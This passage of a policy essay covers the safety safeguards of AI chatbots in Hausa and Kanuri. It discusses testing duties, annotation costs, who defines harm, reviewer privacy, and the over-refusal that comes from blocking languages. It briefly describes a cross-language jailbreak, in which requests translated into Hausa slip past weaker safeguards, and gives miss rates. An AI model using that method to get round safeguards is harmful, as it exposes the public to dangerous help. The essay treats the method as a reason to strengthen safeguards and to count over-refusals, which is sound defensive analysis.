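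Requiring a minimum score before a company can advertise a language would stop it from selling a "Hausa assistant" whose safeguards it has never checked in Hausa. The company would lose some time and perhaps some sales. But the rule has a large loophole, because models also answer in languages their developers don't advertise. One of the two models that Vij and colleagues tested officially supported only English but could still answer in other languages. A developer could avoid the requirement by leaving Kanuri off its list of advertised languages while people continued to use the model in Kanuri.

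Tying the duty to test safeguards to a model's ability in a language would close much of that loophole. Once a model can answer ordinary Kanuri questions reasonably well, its developer would have to test its safeguards in Kanuri, even if it doesn't advertise support for the language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggests a compatible approach, with full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. It doesn't specify how high that floor should be, which would determine whether it protects speakers of those languages.

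Where no classifier works in a language, developers can translate messages into English and classify the translation, though this adds expense and delay. For a Kanuri message, tests should cover every step from translation to the final decision, not only the English classifier. If another company does the translation, developers also need to check how it stores users' private messages.

### The price of annotation in one language

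AfriGuard's set for one language is a reasonable model for an estimate. Azime and colleagues paid more than the average daily wage in each country but do not give the rates, so the times and wages here are assumptions. People correct machine translations in Hausa but are assumed to translate mostly by hand in Kanuri.

| Work | Assumption | Hausa, hours | Kanuri, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scenarios | 500 scenarios, 3 people, 1 minute each | 25 | 25 |
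| Labelling prompts | 2,000 prompts, 3 people, 1 minute each | 100 | 100 |
| Correcting or translating prompts | 3 minutes each in Hausa, 10 in Kanuri | 100 | 333 |
| Correcting or translating answers | 6 minutes each in Hausa, 20 in Kanuri | 200 | 667 |
| Second check of translations | 4,000 texts, 2 minutes each | 133 | 133 |
| Coordination | A quarter of the hours above | 140 | 315 |
| Total | | about 700 | about 1,570 |

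At $10 an hour, the Hausa work costs about $7,000. The Kanuri work costs about $31,500 at $20 an hour, a higher rate because translators are scarcer. Adding 50% for recruitment, training, software and support for people who read disturbing material raises the estimates to roughly $10,500 and $47,000. Checking each new model's answers to 1,000 test prompts would cost another $600, with three people labeling each answer at the $0.20 a label that TukaBench paid.

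These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, mainly because long answers take longer to translate. They exclude the salaries of the researchers who design the project and the cost of training a classifier. Even five times the Kanuri estimate, about $236,000, would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Finding people to do the work may be harder than paying for it. The Kanuri work would take four people about ten weeks of full-time work.

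A competition mostly shifts the cost to participants, even if it looks cheaper. The Zindi challenge offered $5,000 in prizes, or about $16 per participant. That may be acceptable when people enter to learn or compete, but a developer should not depend on contests for routine safety work.

Local reviewers are a continuing cost, and a bad classifier increases it. If reviewers spend a minute on every flag and earn $10 an hour, reviewing 100,000 messages costs about $180 with Classifier A and $1,340 with Classifier B. Annotating 2,000 prompts would pay for itself after about 900,000 messages if it brought the Hausa classifier up to A's standard, but it is optimistic to expect that much improvement from 2,000 prompts.

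The company also needs a way for people to report incidents in Hausa. Someone who receives a scam text written by a chatbot may never have used the chatbot, so the reporting form should not require an account. It should also accept voice messages. One person who reads Hausa could probably handle the reports at first, if they can pass urgent cases to the team that closes accounts.

### Who decides what counts as harm

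Native speakers can grade thousands of answers without having any say over what the grades mean. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises published by the government network. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. The African teams that controlled only the design were at most partially independent.

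Kenya is the network's only African member, and its role grew from annotating answers to writing tasks. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models, and Singapore's scoring system determined whether an agent passed Kenya's fraud tasks. Poverty cannot fully explain this, since Canada has no documented runs either. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

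The scoring rules matter because whether a response is harmful can depend on the country. Canada's reviewers found that one prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem was harmless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired. In a more dangerous example from the Frontier Model Forum, an answer about biological materials may carry little risk in a country that controls access to them but much more in one that does not.

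AfriGuard shows that local sources can add new categories of risk. Azime and colleagues drew one of its ten categories, ethical and moral risk, only from a 2025 paper proposing an African agenda for AI safety. The other nine also appear in JailbreakBench or in American companies' policies. Ethical and moral risk is one of the hardest categories for models to recognise, probably partly because it is vague, but they may also have had less training on it.

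A developer that gives local people control over what counts as harmful must still decide whose views to follow. A state official, a religious leader and a women's organisation in Kano might disagree about whether a chatbot should answer questions about contraception or criticism of the government. If the developer lets the government write the list of harms, the government can use the safety classifier for censorship. It would be safer for the developer to keep a short common list, including fraud and instructions for weapons, and let a varied local panel propose additions. The developer should publish the list and the panel's membership, and record disagreements instead of averaging the members' views.

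Stronger monitoring can also threaten users' privacy, because a reviewer has to read the messages that a classifier flags. With Classifier B in Hausa and Classifier A in English, a harmless message in Hausa would be eight times as likely to reach a reviewer as one in English. In a small language community, a local reviewer might recognise the user.

Developers can reduce this risk by hiding names from reviewers, deleting harmless conversations quickly and recording who opens each conversation. They should never treat the use of Kanuri as suspicious in itself. When the police request information, developers should require a legal order and have a second speaker check the translation. They could also publish how many accounts they review and refer to the police in each language, unless the number is small enough to identify someone. These protections slow down investigations, but people in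 northeast Nigeria have good reason to fear being wrongly referred to the police more than they fear a delay.

### Objections to equal protection

Under the ability-based duty, full safety testing in Kanuri begins only when a model becomes useful in the language. Until then, asking each new model a few dozen ordinary questions in Kanuri would be enough to notice when that happens. This answers most of the objection that testing is a waste of money while models are too weak in Kanuri to help an attacker. The objection is probably right for small models today, and the remaining risk may well be low. But as models improve, they can start giving harmful help where they once deflected, and a developer that waits for an incident will have no test prompts or reviewers ready.

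Better Hausa safeguards will not stop attackers who can get the same help in English, and organised groups can often use English. But weak Hausa safeguards also help English-speaking attackers, who can translate their requests into Hausa. If safeguards miss 5 per cent of harmful requests in English and 40 per cent in Hausa, an attacker who translates 100 requests can get 40 answers instead of 5. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test jailbreaks in more languages than ordinary use would justify.

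The objection also assumes that every harm involves an attacker. In GSMA's benchmark, 7.7 per cent of the tests concern unsafe medical advice and 9.3 per cent concern misinformation. A mother who asks in Hausa about the dose of a child's medicine is not looking for the weakest safeguard, and the option of asking in English doesn't help her if she doesn't speak it.

The easiest option would be to block languages that the model handles badly. This would bring missed harm close to zero, but over-refusal would be 100 per cent. In the example with 100,000 messages, the developer would turn away 99,900 harmless ones to stop 100 harmful ones. Many senders of those 100 could switch to Hausa or English, but people who speak only Kanuri could not. A block on Kanuri would also catch some messages in other languages, because language identification software makes mistakes, and it would not affect open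 models that people run themselves.

A narrower block is easier to defend. If a model cannot follow ordinary Kanuri questions, people lose little when it replies that it does not work in Kanuri yet. If it can, the developer could allow everyday conversation but switch off riskier functions, such as sending messages or moving money, until the safeguards pass a test. In either case, the developer should publish the restriction and count every harmless request it stops as an over-refusal in the Kanuri results.
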